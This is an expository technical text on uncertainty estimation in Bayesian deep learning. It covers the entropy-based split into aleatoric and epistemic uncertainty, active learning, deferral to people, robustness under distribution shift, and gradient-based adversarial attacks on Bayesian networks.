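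Under most of these explanations, the assumptions are at fault, not Bayes' rule. A developer who doesn't know which explanation applies still has to choose $T$ by checking predictions on labelled data. A value that suits a curated training set may be too low for the data the system receives after release, which has noisier labels and still includes the ambiguous cases.

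## Separating noise from ignorance, and using the difference

A Bayesian average of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Every plausible setting of the weights may give 0.5, as might happen with a photograph so blurred that specialists disagree about it. Or half of the settings may give almost 1 and the other half almost 0, because the training data did not determine the answer. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and attribute it to noise in the data, which more training data would not remove. They call the second kind epistemic, because it comes from what the model has not learned. An operator who sees only the average cannot tell which kind it is.

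### Splitting the entropy

The entropy of a prediction $p$ is $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 nats when the prediction assigns all probability to one class and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability equally between two classes.

Suppose $M$ members, either weight settings drawn from a posterior or the networks of a deep ensemble, give predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ with average $\bar p$. The average KL divergence of the members from $\bar p$ measures how much they disagree. Since the members' probabilities for class $k$ average to $\bar p_k$, it simplifies:

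$$\frac1M\sum_m\sum_k p_{m,k}\log\frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}=H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Moving one term across gives the usual split. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, write it for any distribution over predictions:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I(Y;\theta\mid x,D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

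The mutual information $I$ measures how much, on average, learning the label would reduce uncertainty about the weights. The table gives the split for two pairs of members and for the two skin photographs from the previous section.

| Members' probabilities | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
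| Familiar camera: 0.95, 0.90, 0.97 | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Unfamiliar camera: 0.95, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.693 | 0.449 | 0.244 |

For the unfamiliar camera, about a third of the entropy comes from disagreement.

### Asking for a label

An adaptive system can seldom afford a label for every input, so it has to choose which ones to request. This is called active learning. A rule known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) picks the input with the highest mutual information from a pool $\mathcal U$ of unlabelled ones:

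$$x_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{x\in\mathcal U} I(Y;\theta\mid x,D)$$

If two equally plausible ensemble members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, observing the label makes one member 99 times as plausible as the other. If both give it 0.5, the label doesn't change their relative plausibility. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so total entropy is the same, and this rule must separate noise from ignorance to distinguish the two cases.

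Experiments only partly support the rule. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) reports that BALD chose more useful labels than total entropy did. *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026), a software package and benchmark, found the opposite on tabular data, where no method beat an ordinary network that requested labels for the inputs whose top two class probabilities were closest. On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues suggest that noise is high near class boundaries, where labels are also useful.

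Poor estimates of ignorance may not be the only cause. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) used images that many people had labelled, and treated the spread of votes as the true probabilities. This made it possible to calculate a model's regret on each image, which is its expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor. On images of subjects such as plankton and trees, requesting labels for those with the highest true regret worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. A label's value depends on how much it improves predictions on all other inputs, and a model can be very wrong about an image that resembles almost nothing else, so labelling that image may do little for other predictions.

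### Exploring by acting on one guess

Some systems learn only from the results of their own actions. Thompson sampling draws one weight setting from the posterior and takes the action that would be best if that setting were true:

$$\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D),\qquad a=\arg\max_a \mathbb E[\text{reward}\mid x,a,\theta]$$

Suppose a clinic's software chooses between two reminder messages. Long use has shown that message A gets a reply half the time. Message B has had one reply in three attempts, so with a uniform prior its estimated reply rate is 0.4. If the software always sent the message with the higher estimated rate, it would never try B again. Thompson sampling instead draws a reply rate for B from its posterior and sends B if the draw exceeds 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. After 120 replies in 300 attempts, the estimate is still 0.4 but the posterior is much narrower, so the software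 sends B about three times in 10,000.

This method never computes an entropy, but it still depends on separating ignorance from noise. If the software instead simulated one patient's reply to each message and sent the message that did better, breaking ties at random, it would choose B 45% of the time after 300 attempts, just as it would after three, because learning more does not make individual replies less random. A deep ensemble can roughly substitute for posterior sampling if the software picks one member and acts on its predictions. On a non-stationary stream, a posterior that assumes fixed weights becomes too narrow, and the software would not detect a shift in patients' preference toward B.

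### Passing the case to a person

In selective prediction, the system defers to a person when its confidence falls below a threshold, which should be $1-c$ if an error has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of $c$. This rule uses only the averaged prediction, so total uncertainty is enough. But it assumes that the person will answer correctly. A specialist may do no better than the network on the blurred photograph but easily classify the one on which the ensemble members disagree. If the specialist has time for only one, the system can use the split between noise and ignorance to choose which to send.

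Paplhám and colleagues combine the two cases. Let $A(x)$ be the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer on an input, and $E(x)$ the regret. They prove that an operator who limits both the expected loss and the regret on answered inputs, and wants to answer as many as possible, should defer when

$$(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)>\tau,\qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le1$$

At $\lambda=\tfrac12$ this ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at $\lambda=1$ by regret alone. Suppose one photograph has $A=0.30$ and $E=0.05$, and another has $A=0.10$ and $E=0.20$. The noisier photograph goes to the specialist first when $\lambda$ is below 0.57, and second when $\lambda$ is above 0.57. The theorem applies to the true values of $A$ and $E$, which a deployed system can only estimate.

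### Whether each term has one meaning

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" and "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities that need not agree. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the entropy that predictions would still have after training on infinite data, or the average entropy of the ensemble members' predictions. "Epistemic uncertainty" can mean the spread of the weights, the entropy that infinite data would remove, or the mutual information. The weights can differ widely without affecting any prediction, as when two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units.

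The coin that gave 7 heads in ten flips shows how far apart these quantities can be. The next flip has an entropy of 0.637, which splits into an average entropy of 0.597 and a mutual information of 0.040. If the coin really lands heads 90% of the time, infinite flips would lower the entropy to 0.325, a reduction almost eight times the mutual information. If the coin is fair, they would raise it to 0.693. The mutual information is a forecast of this change based on only ten flips. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept it as an estimator but warn that it can be very inaccurate. In their simple test models, it tracked what the next observation would reveal about the weights more closely than it tracked the long-run fall in entropy, which may be why it can still help to choose which examples to label.

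They propose starting from a decision instead. Someone must choose an action $a$ before knowing the truth $z$, and a loss $\ell(a,z)$ gives the cost of each combination. The uncertainty in a belief $p$ is the expected loss of the best available action:

$$h[p]=\min_a\ \mathbb E_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(a,z)\big]$$

With squared error as the loss, $h$ is the variance, and with the log score it is the entropy. Other losses give quite different results. Suppose a missed melanoma has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1. A biopsy is the best action at a melanoma probability of either 0.5 or 0.1, but its expected loss is 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. By this measure, the doctor is more uncertain at 0.1, although entropy is highest at 0.5.

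The reducible part is then the expected fall in $h$ after $m$ more observations:

$$h[p_n]-\mathbb E\big[h[p_{n+m}]\big]$$

This definition applies to any learning method, Bayesian or not, but it requires stating how the new data will be collected and how the model will update. That suits an adaptive system, whose operator may want to know how much the next hundred labels would help. This is hard to compute because the model has to simulate labels that have not been collected yet, and its simulations are least reliable after a distribution shift.

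### Whether more data tells them apart

In the textbook distinction, more data removes epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating both kinds, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty too. For example, a second photograph from another angle may settle an ambiguous case, and a chatbot can ask a follow-up question. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) adds that researchers disagree about errors caused by too simple a model. Some call these errors aleatoric because more data would not fix them, while others call them epistemic because a better model would.

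Epistemic uncertainty can persist through any amount of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two kinds of input. The training data contain only the first kind, whose labels are coin flips. A single hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the label of every input of the second kind. For an input of the second kind, all the uncertainty is mutual information, and it stays at 0.69 nats even after a million examples of the first kind, but one label from the second kind reduces it to zero.

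In practice, the unseen kind of input might just be rare. If one input in a thousand belongs to it, 1,000 labelled examples still have a 37% chance of including none. Young therefore separates ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that requires data from somewhere else. Young acknowledges that most practitioners would probably reply that by "reducible" they only meant reducible by some data. But a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the usual kind relies on the stricter meaning, that more of the same data would reduce it.

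Hofman and colleagues showed the split working as intended on a data stream, using a collection of decision trees that updated after every example. After an abrupt change in the inputs, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the trees learned the new region, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisier. This was a single illustration, and it covered only covariate shift.

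A concept shift can leave the mutual information low, because it measures ignorance only among the possibilities that the model allows for. In the earlier coin example, the mutual information for the next flip is only about 0.0005 nats after the coin is replaced, although the estimate is badly wrong. Similarly, the members of a sepsis ensemble trained in 2019 could have agreed almost perfectly on how to interpret a fever in April 2020.

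### Whether disagreement measures ignorance

Ensemble members can also agree for the wrong reason. Young showed this by training ensembles of eight small networks on a noisy version of the two-kinds example, with many simulated cases in which the hidden bit varied. The correct epistemic term was 0.368 nats throughout. The ensembles' estimate was 0.231 early in training and 0.00035 at the end, because every member had learned to answer 0.5. That answer is correct and well calibrated, but the members no longer disagree. Members drawn from a true posterior would have answered 0.1 or 0.9, and their disagreement would have given the right value.

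A deep ensemble trained once on a single dataset behaves differently. For linear models with more weights than examples and no noise, Young derives the variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$:

$$\text{variance}=\alpha^2\,\|P_Nx\|^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the spread of the random starting weights, and $P_N$ keeps only the part of $x$ that the training data leave undetermined. The exact Bayesian answer has the same form, with the prior standard deviation $\tau$ in place of $\alpha$. Young concludes that the developer's choice of starting weights determines the estimate. The choice does determine the estimate's size, but the estimate differs from the exact answer by the same factor, $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, for every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior would. A rule that needs only a ranking would still work, but one that compares ignorance with noise or with a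 fixed threshold could fail.

Even a perfect posterior doesn't settle which belief counts as the most ignorant. For example, one belief about a coin's chance of heads might be uniform from 0 to 1, while another puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1. Both have a total entropy of 0.693 nats.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
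| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.083 |
| Half on 0, half on 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.250 |

The split belief represents as much ignorance as possible if ignorance means disagreement, but almost none if it means the range of models still possible, because only two remain. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) find it counter-intuitive that total entropy does not distinguish someone who knows nothing from someone who has ruled out everything except two values. Their axioms require the uniform belief to represent the most ignorance, a requirement that mutual information and variance both violate. Kirchhof and colleagues consider both views well founded. The disagreement view seems more useful for choosing a label, since a single flip settles the split belief completely but barely narrows the uniform one.

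### How strongly the two estimates correlate

If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates measured different things, they should often rank inputs differently. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods on ImageNet, including deep ensembles, Laplace and SWAG. The rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means identical rankings. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

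Some correlation between the estimates of noise and ignorance is unavoidable. Both are non-negative and add up to the total uncertainty, so both must be small for the many images that a network classifies with confidence. ImageNet also contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so ignorance is also higher for them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that the unavoidable correlation is 0.45 or less. They obtained a correlation of only 0.15 by pairing an ordinary network's uncertainty with a separate measure of distance from the training data.

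Paplhám and colleagues reply that noise and ignorance may really be correlated. On CIFAR-10 images with about fifty human labels each, the true aleatoric component and the true regret had a correlation of 0.87, so a high correlation between estimates can be accurate. Even on two image collections where total loss and regret ranked images quite differently, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than its best single estimate. Their reply defends the idea of separate components but offers little support for current estimates of them.

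Training each component's estimate directly may work better. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a text classifier with a separate output for noise, trained on how much human annotators disagreed. Removing that output lowered the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and human disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356 and left the epistemic estimate unchanged. This training requires several labels per input, which few deployed systems have. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compared 19 combinations of methods and found that deep ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best and that an ensemble of ordinary networks was sufficient for most purposes.

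### Evidential networks and sets of probabilities

An evidential network is meant to separate noise from ignorance in a single pass. It outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class instead of a probability, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution over the possible class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k$ divided by the total, and a larger total means more evidence. With two classes, values of 1 and 1 give a prediction of 0.5 with a mutual information of 0.193, while 50 and 50 give the same prediction with a mutual information of 0.005.

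The main criticism is that ordinary labels cannot train a network to output the right amount of evidence. Young cites a 2022 proof by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that minimising a loss does not reward accurate estimates of ignorance. If the loss depends only on the predicted probability, it is the same for the outputs (1, 1) and (50, 50). Another common loss averages the negative log-probability of the label over the whole Dirichlet distribution. When the label is equally likely to be either class, this loss is 1.00 for (1, 1) and 0.70 for (50, 50), so training favours outputs that overstate the evidence. Developers add a penalty to counteract this, and its strength largely determines the network's apparent ignorance.

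Experiments mostly support the criticism. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues found that two evidential methods were worse than a single ordinary network at deciding which inputs to decline, and among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the same two methods were unusually good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But the networks were less accurate, which cancelled the advantage when the networks could decline to answer.

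A credal set is a set of probability distributions that the system treats as possible, without weighting them. For example, the probability of melanoma might be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. A doctor who orders a biopsy when the probability is above 0.2 would want more information, but could act on a range from 0.3 to 0.6. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) builds such sets with a network that can assign belief to a group of classes, such as "melanoma or mole", without dividing it between them. The width of the resulting range measures ignorance. Ten classes form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selection, such as 20.

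A credal set doesn't need a prior over models, but someone still has to choose its width. The range from 0 to 1 always contains the true probability but gives the doctor no useful information. Hofman and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 images with repeated human labels. The methods whose sets contained the distribution of human labels more often also produced larger sets.

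## How Bayesian averages fare on shifted and adversarial inputs

Researchers disagree about what a distribution over weights represents, but they can still test its predictions on data that differ from the training set. Averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the distribution should help on such data if the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because the average then becomes less confident where accuracy drops. This lower confidence improves calibration when the networks are overconfident, but worsens it when they are already underconfident.

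### Confidence under growing corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of such methods under distribution shift. They corrupted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, at five severity levels, and left the networks unchanged. The table gives the ECE for a median corruption and for one at the upper quartile. They did not get mean-field variational inference to work on ImageNet.

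| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Mean-field variational | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as corruption increased, but ensembles held up best. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement at medium to high corruption, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. An ensemble of five gave most of the benefit of a much larger one.

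Temperature scaling corrects confidence by a fixed amount, while overconfidence grows with the shift. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the categories with random ones, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble did not improve calibration there either, with an ECE of 10.0%, but its median Brier score, summed over both outcomes, was better than the single network's (0.366 against 0.385). People clicked on about a quarter of the advertisements, so always predicting 25% would have scored about 0.375, and the single network did no better than that on the typical corrupted dataset.

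A method with a low ECE could also predict poorly. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ordinary network's median ECE but a slightly worse Brier score (0.754 against 0.733). No method worked well on inputs from unknown classes. When Ovadia and colleagues mixed DNA sequences from ten known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

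These networks date from a time when image classifiers were usually overconfident. For newer, underconfident ones, averaging might improve calibration less, or worsen it.

### Why a more accurate posterior did worse

Ensembles and dropout are crude approximations to a posterior. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a closer approximation was less robust, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate method available for small networks. They start from an earlier result for a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean images, but under the most severe pixelation it scored 44% and the ordinary network scored 69%.

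They explain this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose border pixels are black in every training image. Let $w$ be a first-layer weight attached to one of these pixels. The network multiplies $w$ by zero for every training image, so $w$ has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta\mid D)=p(\theta_{\text{rest}}\mid D)\,p(w)$$

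After 60,000 images, the posterior for $w$ is still the same as its prior. Ordinary training shrinks $w$ to zero because it penalises large weights and $w$ doesn't improve the fit.

Suppose a corruption gives 100 border pixels a value of 1. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, these pixels add a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{100}=1$ to a hidden unit's input. In the ordinary network they add nothing. The random amounts differ between sampled networks and would average to zero if the network were linear. But a unit that computes $\max(0,z)$ keeps the positive amounts and drops the negative ones, so with no other input its average output is 0.40 instead of zero. Drawing more samples does not help. Under a brightness corruption, the Bayesian average classified 22.3% of digits correctly with 100 samples and 23.4% with 1,200.

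Few real datasets have inputs that never vary, but many have inputs that vary only together. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in training, and the network computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The data determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. If both have a prior standard deviation of 1, the difference keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. For a noisy input of (1.5, 0.5), the output is

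$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=(w_1+w_2)\cdot 1+(w_1-w_2)\cdot 0.5$$

and its standard deviation is 0.71. Ordinary training makes the two weights equal, so the noise cancels. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior matches the prior along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, and they extend the result to the small image patches that a convolutional network processes.

This explains why random noise hurt the Bayesian averages much more than moving or rotating the digits did. Noise breaks the fixed relations between pixels, while moving or rotating a digit largely preserves them. In a direct test, Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network.

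### Why cruder approximations escaped

The next table shows accuracy on MNIST for a small fully connected network.

| Method | Unmodified | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

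In the example with two equal pixels, mean-field inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian, so it can narrow the distribution of the weights' sum only by narrowing both Gaussians, which also narrows the distribution of their difference. The independence assumption therefore protects the approximation against noise, even though it also makes it inaccurate. It does not protect against noise in a pixel that is always black, because an independent Gaussian can match the prior on that pixel's weight exactly.

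Deep ensembles average ordinary networks, whose unused weights shrink during training because of the penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, the weights attached to black pixels would stay at their random starting values, and the ensemble would have much the same problem as the posterior. SWAG and dropout also build on an ordinary trained network, so they largely avoid this problem too.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that many of the corrupted images are still easy to recognise, and that a noisy border should not make a good model fail. They are replying to a possible defence of the Bayesian average, that it ought to be uncertain about inputs that never varied in training. The posterior does follow correctly from the prior, so the problem is the prior, which treats every pixel as equally likely to matter.

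The same problem can arise with very little data, because many relations then hold among the training examples by chance. With 50 training images, the Bayesian average was right on 53.4% of test digits and the ordinary network on 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both were right on about 90%. A system that must learn a new hospital's images from a few dozen labels would be closer to the 50-image case.

### A prior matched to the training inputs

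Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the first layer that expects small weights wherever the inputs hardly vary. It is a Gaussian with the covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha s^2+\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, the weights attached to black pixels have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the 100 border pixels in the earlier example shift the hidden unit by about 0.1 instead of 1.

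With this prior, the Bayesian average was roughly as robust as a deep ensemble for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It still did worse than an ordinary network when the corruption changed the contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the prior helped little until Izmailov and colleagues added a second prior that limited the sum of the weights in each filter. Sharpening the posterior, as in the cold posterior effect, reduced the damage from noise but made little difference on average.

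The prior cannot help when the misleading inputs vary in the training data. In one test, ten added pixels revealed each digit's class in the training images but were uninformative in the test images. These pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights. For a fully connected network, accuracy fell from 90.8% with the usual prior to 87.0% with the new one. For a convolutional network, accuracy was 64% with both priors, while an ensemble reached 73.0%.

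A prior of this kind also assumes that an input that never varied in past data is unimportant. This is reasonable for the border pixels of a digit image, but not for a smoke sensor that has never gone off. Both have zero variance in the past data, so telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the input measures.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Artificial corruptions change one thing at a time, whereas a move to another laboratory may change the animals, the equipment and the labelling rules together. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested Bayesian averaging under such conditions, on the task of labelling each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep.

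They trained on 169 day-long recordings of genetically normal mice from the drug company Lundbeck, then tested on 36 more from the same source and on five shifted cohorts. One shifted cohort consisted of 28 Lundbeck recordings of mice with a narcolepsy genotype. The other four contained 22 recordings from outside laboratories: two cohorts of normal mice, one of mutant mice and one of rats. The outside laboratories also recorded a different type of brain signal on one of the three channels.

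The study compared nine approximations on two network designs. U-Sleep is a convolutional network from human sleep research, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that carries information between windows. Besides methods used in other experiments, the nine included SWA, which uses the average weights from SWAG as a single network, and variational gradient descent, which learns the mean of a Gaussian but keeps its spread fixed. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG are ensembles of ten SWA and ten SWAG solutions, respectively. Each cell below gives accuracy, then ECE, in per cent.

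| Method | U-Sleep, familiar mice | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar mice | CNN-GRU, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 93.8 / 1.7 | 84.6 / 7.7 | 94.6 / 1.5 | 86.4 / 7.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 93.8 / 1.6 | 84.6 / 7.2 | 94.6 / 1.5 | 86.4 / 7.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 93.8 / 1.7 | 84.6 / 7.7 | 94.6 / 1.5 | 86.4 / 7.1 |
| SWA | 95.3 / 1.4 | 85.8 / 6.3 | 95.4 / 1.6 | 85.9 / 7.1 |
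| SWAG | 95.4 / 1.6 | 86.7 / 5.5 | 95.5 / 2.0 | 86.8 / 7.0 |
| Variational gradient descent | 94.2 / 3.7 | 82.1 / 8.1 | 95.2 / 2.6 | 87.9 / 7.6 |
| Mean-field variational | 94.4 / 7.3 | 85.1 / 10.0 | 94.7 / 3.8 | 87.4 / 8.2 |
| Langevin | 95.4 / 3.0 | 86.8 / 6.2 | 95.1 / 1.6 | 87.2 / 6.7 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 95.4 / 2.1 | 89.0 / 4.7 | 95.1 / 1.4 | 88.0 / 6.6 |
| MultiSWA | 95.6 / 1.5 | 88.8 / 4.4 | 95.5 / 1.6 | 85.8 / 7.2 |
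| MultiSWAG | 95.6 / 1.7 | 88.9 / 4.8 | 95.5 / 2.0 | 86.8 / 7.2 |

On familiar mice, the best method raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for U-Sleep and 0.9 for CNN-GRU. There was more room for improvement on the shifted cohorts, where the ensemble raised U-Sleep's accuracy by 4.4 points and cut its Brier score from 24.2 to 16.2 (Sørensen and colleagues multiply the score by 100). Temperature scaling changed little, so averaging must do more than lower every prediction's confidence by the same factor.

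Sørensen and colleagues conclude that methods which cover several basins are the most robust, and their rankings support this. They ranked all 24 combinations of method and design by log score in each cohort. The average rank was 4.4 for MultiSWAG, 6.1 for MultiSWA and 6.7 for the plain ensemble, compared with 8.7 for SWAG, the best single-basin method. But the result depends heavily on U-Sleep. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA was less accurate on the shifted cohorts than the ordinary network, while variational gradient descent, which covers only one basin, almost matched the ensemble. No method reduced CNN-GRU's calibration error on those cohorts by more than half a percentage point.

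Part of U-Sleep's improvement may come from unstable training, because an ensemble of ten hides the effect of a bad run. The ordinary network's accuracy on shifted data had a 95% interval of ±3.5 points, based on five training runs. The intervals for the ensembles are probably too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues drew all the ensembles from the same 20 trained networks.

Last-layer Laplace made no visible difference, probably because 3.5 million labelled windows leave little uncertainty about one small layer. Mean-field inference raised the ECE on familiar mice, apparently by making predictions too cautious. Spindle, an older program that combines a convolutional network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another, reached 88.6% accuracy on the shifted cohorts without averaging over weights. U-Sleep's ensemble was only slightly more accurate, though Spindle's ECE was 8.9%.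 Spindle's designers built it to work across laboratories and species, using the recordings that make up four of the five shifted cohorts.

### Whether to add uncertainty within each basin

MultiSWAG takes 30 samples around each of its ten members, so each prediction needs 300 passes through a network instead of ten. Sørensen and colleagues cite *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) as finding that adding such local detail can improve an ensemble's results on shifted data but worsen them on familiar data. Michael Riis Andersen is an author of both papers.

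Comparing MultiSWAG with MultiSWA is a fair test of this because both use the same ten training runs and differ only in the samples that MultiSWAG draws around each member. With CNN-GRU, the samples raised accuracy on the shifted cohorts from 85.8% to 86.8% and improved the Brier score from 20.9 to 19.3. On familiar mice, accuracy stayed the same and the ECE rose from 1.6% to 2.0%, which matches the trade-off that Jordahn and colleagues found. With U-Sleep, the samples made almost no difference, despite the extra passes they require.

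### What the uncertainty could detect

Sørensen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy of the predictions could identify shifted recordings, windows with signal artifacts, and windows on which two human scorers disagreed. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target case has higher entropy than a randomly chosen non-target case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table compares the ordinary network with the best averaging method for each task, which slightly favors averaging.

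| Task | U-Sleep, ordinary | U-Sleep, best average | CNN-GRU, ordinary | CNN-GRU, best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted recordings | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Artifacts | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement between scorers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The ordinary U-Sleep network was, if anything, more confident about windows with artifacts than about clean ones, and some averaging methods corrected this. The ordinary networks already detected disagreement between scorers fairly well, and averaging did not systematically improve on them. This makes sense if scorers disagree because the signal is ambiguous, since comparing several networks mainly reveals what the training data left undetermined. In the U-Sleep ensemble, the aleatoric part of the entropy detected disagreement with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for the epistemic part. Across all the methods, though,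 the aleatoric part was not consistently better than total entropy.

Averaging also helped in choosing which windows to leave to a person. On the shifted cohorts, MultiSWAG reduced U-Sleep's average risk across the risk–coverage curve from 5.4% to 2.6%, and the ensemble reduced CNN-GRU's from 5.5% to 3.6%. But Spindle recognised shifted recordings better than any of the averaged models, with an AUROC of 0.88, so an operator who only wants a warning of unfamiliar data may not need a distribution over weights.

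### Whether averaging stops an attacker

Adversarial perturbations differ from distribution shift because an attacker chooses their direction, usually by following the gradient of the loss. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) proves that this gradient averages to zero over the exact posterior in the limit of unlimited data and a sufficiently large network. In that limit, the average gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow.

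Roughly, the argument is that with unlimited data, the network fits perfectly wherever training inputs can occur, so the loss has no slope along the directions in which those inputs vary. Along the other directions, the argument goes, the weights keep their prior spread and are as likely to be positive as negative, so the slopes cancel in the Bayesian average.

These are the same undetermined weights that made the Bayesian average fail under noise. For example, suppose the score for the correct class is $2+wx$, where $x$ was zero throughout training and $w$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. At $x=0$, both settings give the correct class a probability of 0.88 and their gradients cancel, so the average's gradient gives no sign that changing $x$ would lower this probability. At $x=4$, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.12, so the average drops to 0.56. If the network with $w=-1$ were used on its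 own, an attacker could easily fool it. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) stresses that, in the limit, the average resists gradient attacks even if the individual networks do not.

Both papers also report experiments where Bayesian networks resisted gradient attacks better than ordinary ones, and the 2022 paper found the same for attacks that do not use gradients. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) dispute such results in *Attacking Bayes*. They used fairly simple attacks to break Bayesian networks, including ones sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and they report conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that claimed inherent robustness. Their attacks changed the predicted labels and also defeated uncertainty-based detection of adversarial images and unfamiliar kinds of input. Passing uncertain cases to a person is therefore not a reliable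 way to catch an attack.

The theorem may still be correct, because it concerns a limit that real networks don't reach. They have finite data and finite width, and operators average a finite number of samples. Poor approximation of the posterior is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate method available.

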